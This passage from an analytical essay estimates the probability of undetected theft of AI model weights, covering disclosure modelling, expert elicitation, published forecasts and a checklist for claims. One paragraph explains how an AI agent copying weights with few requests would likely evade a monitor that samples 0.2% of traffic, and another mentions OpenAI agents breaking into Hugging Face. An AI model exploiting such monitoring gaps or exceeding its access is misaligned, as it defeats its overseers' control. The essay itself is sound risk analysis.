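| Campaigns with a single 10% chance of becoming public | 33% | 2.6 |
| Campaigns that any one victim can expose | 21% | 1.4 |

If a campaign has only a single chance of being exposed, a theft is less likely, but the expected number of undisclosed thefts is higher because each campaign takes five copies. Anyone who expects shared suppliers to play a role should therefore report both the probability of a theft and the expected number of undisclosed thefts.

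Complete dependence is an extreme assumption. If half of the thefts are independent and half come from campaigns with a single 10% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one theft is 51%. A list of the cloud providers, contractors and security products each developer uses would help to choose the share of thefts attributed to campaigns.

### Thieves who are hard to notice

The most capable thieves are also the least likely to be noticed. This matters less if the mix of thieves is known, because p can then be averaged across all thefts. If skilled spies commit half of all thefts and have a p of 0.01, while everyone else has a p of 0.19, the average is 0.1 and the estimate remains 58%.

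But the mix of thefts probably changes with the rate. If theft is rare, the few cases may mostly be leaks and crimes, which tend to become public, whereas if it is common, states are probably responsible. Setting p to 0.19 for the lowest rate, 0.1 for the middle one and 0.01 for the highest raises the estimate from 58% to 65%, and the expected number of undisclosed thefts from 2.0 to 3.0. With these values, the highest rate is more probable than it was before the update on the public record, because thefts at that rate would stay hidden.

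A separate estimate for each class of thief is clearer. With the original three rates and a p of 0.01, an estimate for spies alone falls only from 68% to 67%. Anthropic's February report excludes three kinds of attacker from the company's security target: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders with continuing access to systems that process weights. An estimator could, for example, put these attackers in one class and everyone else in another.

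The thief's method also affects n. For example, an AI agent might copy weights, and Anthropic monitors its agents partly by sampling their requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of the kind of internal traffic in which the 2026 intrusions occurred. If it samples requests at random, the monitor has a 2% chance of seeing at least one request from an agent that needs ten to copy a file, and an 86% chance if the agent needs 1,000. Other controls might still reveal the copying, but using a single n for all AI agents would ignore this difference.

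### Asking experts for the inputs

Nobody has measured most of these inputs, so an estimator has to ask experts for their judgement. Structured expert judgement is a set of methods for doing this in a way that others can check. The organiser writes precise questions, asks each expert privately, circulates the answers and reasons without names, and lets everyone revise in private. Privacy matters because people otherwise tend to follow the most senior or confident person.

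The organiser should ask about each input separately. Experts who are asked "Have the weights been stolen?" are likely to give one number that mixes the theft rate with the chance of hearing about a theft, and nobody can update that number properly when new evidence arrives. Different inputs also require different experts.

| Input | Question | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How many operations to steal weights from these five developers did states begin between the two dates? | Intelligence analysts |
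| Reaching and copying the weights | Of 100 such operations, how many would obtain a working copy? | Authorised attackers and incident responders |
| Notice probability | Of 100 such thefts, how many would the developer know about by the second date? | Developers' security staff and outside testers |
| Disclosure probability | Of 100 thefts the developer knew about, how many would be public by then? | Lawyers, journalists and former officials |

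Each expert should give a best guess and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. The organiser should not show them the final estimate until they have finished, since they might adjust their inputs to reach a conclusion they like.

The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from the same field, to which the organiser knows the answers and the experts don't. Experts score well if their ranges contain the true answer about as often as they should, and among those who manage this, experts with narrower ranges score higher. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer to only four of ten questions is almost certainly overconfident, because someone with accurate ranges would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts.

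Good test questions are hard to find because nobody knows the true number of unnoticed thefts. The organiser can ask about related facts, such as how long the victims of a recent hacking campaign took to notice it. Questions about the unpublished results of a developer's seeded tests would be even better, because the experts couldn't have read the answers.

Past forecasts can also serve as test questions, but a single one provides little evidence of accuracy. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, asked in *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) whether a leak or hack would release the weights of Meta's OPT-175B before 2023. The median of 57 forecasters was 1%, and the answer was no. Forecasters who answer 1% to every such question will score well until a model's weights leak. The weights of LLaMA, another Meta model, leaked about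 two months after the question closed.

When experts disagree about p, the absence of public cases is evidence about which of them is right and should change their weights. If two equally trusted experts put p at 0.1 and 0.8, the worked example gives 58% and 12%. The absence of public cases is about twice as likely if p is 0.1 (77% against 36%), so the first expert's value should now carry 68% of the weight, and the correct estimate is 43%. Averaging the two results equally gives 35% and averaging the two values of p first gives 32%, which are both too low.

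### Experts with classified knowledge

Some of the best-informed people have seen classified evidence that they can't describe. They would probably struggle to ignore it if asked, so the organiser can put them in a separate group and publish two estimates, one with classified knowledge and one without.

The difference between the officials' estimate and one based only on public evidence gives a rough measure of how strong the classified evidence is. If officials accept the public inputs of the worked example but say 80% where the public evidence supports 58%, their odds are 4 to 1 instead of 1.4 to 1. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.9 for the classified evidence. A reader who disagrees with the public inputs can still multiply their own odds by that ratio, as long as the officials' extra confidence comes from evidence about thefts.

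Several officials may have read the same intelligence report. If two of them say 80%, multiplying their ratios would raise the estimate to 92%, although there is only one piece of evidence. The organiser should ask, through someone with clearance if necessary, how many independent sources the group's answers are based on.

Developers could make better estimates if they knew more of what governments know. Mehta reports that Rosen, the former White House official, thinks AI companies would benefit from access to classified threat assessments. An agency's count of attempts would narrow the estimate of the theft rate, and the developer's logs and test results would help estimate n, but few people can currently see both.

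### Published forecasts

The few published forecasts on weight theft mostly ask whether a theft will become public, not whether it has happened.

Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* is a market on whether Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose before 2027 that a cyberattack probably took the weights of one of its own closed models. The attack must have happened after the market opened, which was about two and a half years before the May 2026 figure, according to a comment. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* also covers past thefts, if a qualifying source blames a Russian actor before 2030. A denial by the victim weighs heavily against a "yes" answer.

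Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…* is about whether the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took any OpenAI weights. A broader question in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* is whether the weights of any frontier lab's AI system will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030.

| Question | When the theft would happen | What must become public | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast |
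|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, four developers | About late 2023 to the end of 2026 | The developer's own disclosure | 41% | About 36 | May 2026 |
| Russian theft | Any time before 2030 | A named Russian actor | 50% | About 3 | December 2025 |
| Metaculus, OpenAI's agents | July 2026 | Confirmation before 2027 | 7% | 14 | September 2026 |
| Metaculus, any frontier lab | Before 2030 | Not specified in the wording | No clear group forecast | 6 | For the 2025 contest |
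| Metaculus, OPT-175B | Before 2023 | The weights themselves | 1% (answer was no) | 57 | 2022 |

None of these questions is about how many thefts have already happened without the developer noticing. A forecasting site would struggle to run such a question because it could never determine the answer.

The 7% for OpenAI's agents is the closest to a forecast about a past theft, but it is the chance both that they took weights and that the theft is confirmed by the end of the year. If a real theft had a 50% chance of being confirmed by then, the 7% would imply a 14% chance that the theft happened. With a 20% chance of confirmation, it would imply 35%.

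Manifold's 41% is weaker evidence than it looks. Traders bet with play money, and one automated trader moved the price from 43.3% to 39.6% with a 78-unit bet. That trader's estimate was 18%, and another trader's was about 25%.

The price is also hard to reconcile with a low disclosure probability. A 41% chance of at least one announcement corresponds to about 0.53 expected announcements. If developers announce a tenth of thefts, that would require more than five thefts. At the worked example's highest rate, four developers would suffer only about 1.2 new thefts in the remaining seven months. Older thefts could also be announced in that time, but the price probably reflects an optimistic view of disclosure or too few traders.

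### A checklist for other people's estimates

Five questions help to judge an estimate or a confident statement about weight theft.

- Does it define the event, including what was taken and whether the copy would run?
- Does it state the exposure, meaning which developers and which dates?
- Does it use a measured notice probability?
- Does it allow for thefts that nobody would ever discover?
- Does it name a finding that would change the number?

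Many public statements are about how vulnerable AI companies are, not whether anyone has tried to steal from them. For example, Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reports Elon Musk's view that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property. This is a claim about the chance that an attempt would succeed, and it doesn't establish that an attempt was made.

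US Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in 2025 that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence and surveillance, according to Anthropic's statement on open-weight models. Anthropic offered a reassurance in its account of the contractors who used its models without permission in April 2026, saying that nobody took any weights.

| Question | Vance's claim of theft | Anthropic's reassurance |
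|---|---|---|
| Defined event | No: "AI" could mean weights, code or outputs | Yes: weights, in one incident |
| Stated exposure | No developers or dates | One developer, for several weeks |
| Measured notice probability | None | None |
| Never-caught thefts | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Finding that would change it | None named | None named, but logs could contradict it |

Vance's claim could be true even if no weights were stolen, since many officials and companies also call distillation theft. Showing that theft has happened depends less on measuring how likely a theft is to be noticed than showing that it hasn't, because one well-documented case would be enough, but Vance identifies no case. As vice president, Vance could have seen classified evidence, so the claim deserves a little weight. If there is a 90% chance that a vice president would say this when a state has stolen weights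 and an 80% chance when none has, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, which would raise the worked example's 58% to 61%.

Anthropic's reassurance is more convincing because it covers a specific incident and is supported by a plausible mechanism. The contractors' key let them send requests to models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but such a key doesn't normally give access to the weight files. Anthropic therefore doesn't need a high chance of noticing thefts to be right about this incident.

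But the incident covers only three weeks at one developer. That is about 0.06 developer-years, or 0.4% of the 15 developer-years in the example, so even complete certainty about those weeks would barely change the estimate. Anthropic found out through an outside tip, which is more informative because it is a reason to choose a lower value for n at developers whose monitoring nobody has tested.
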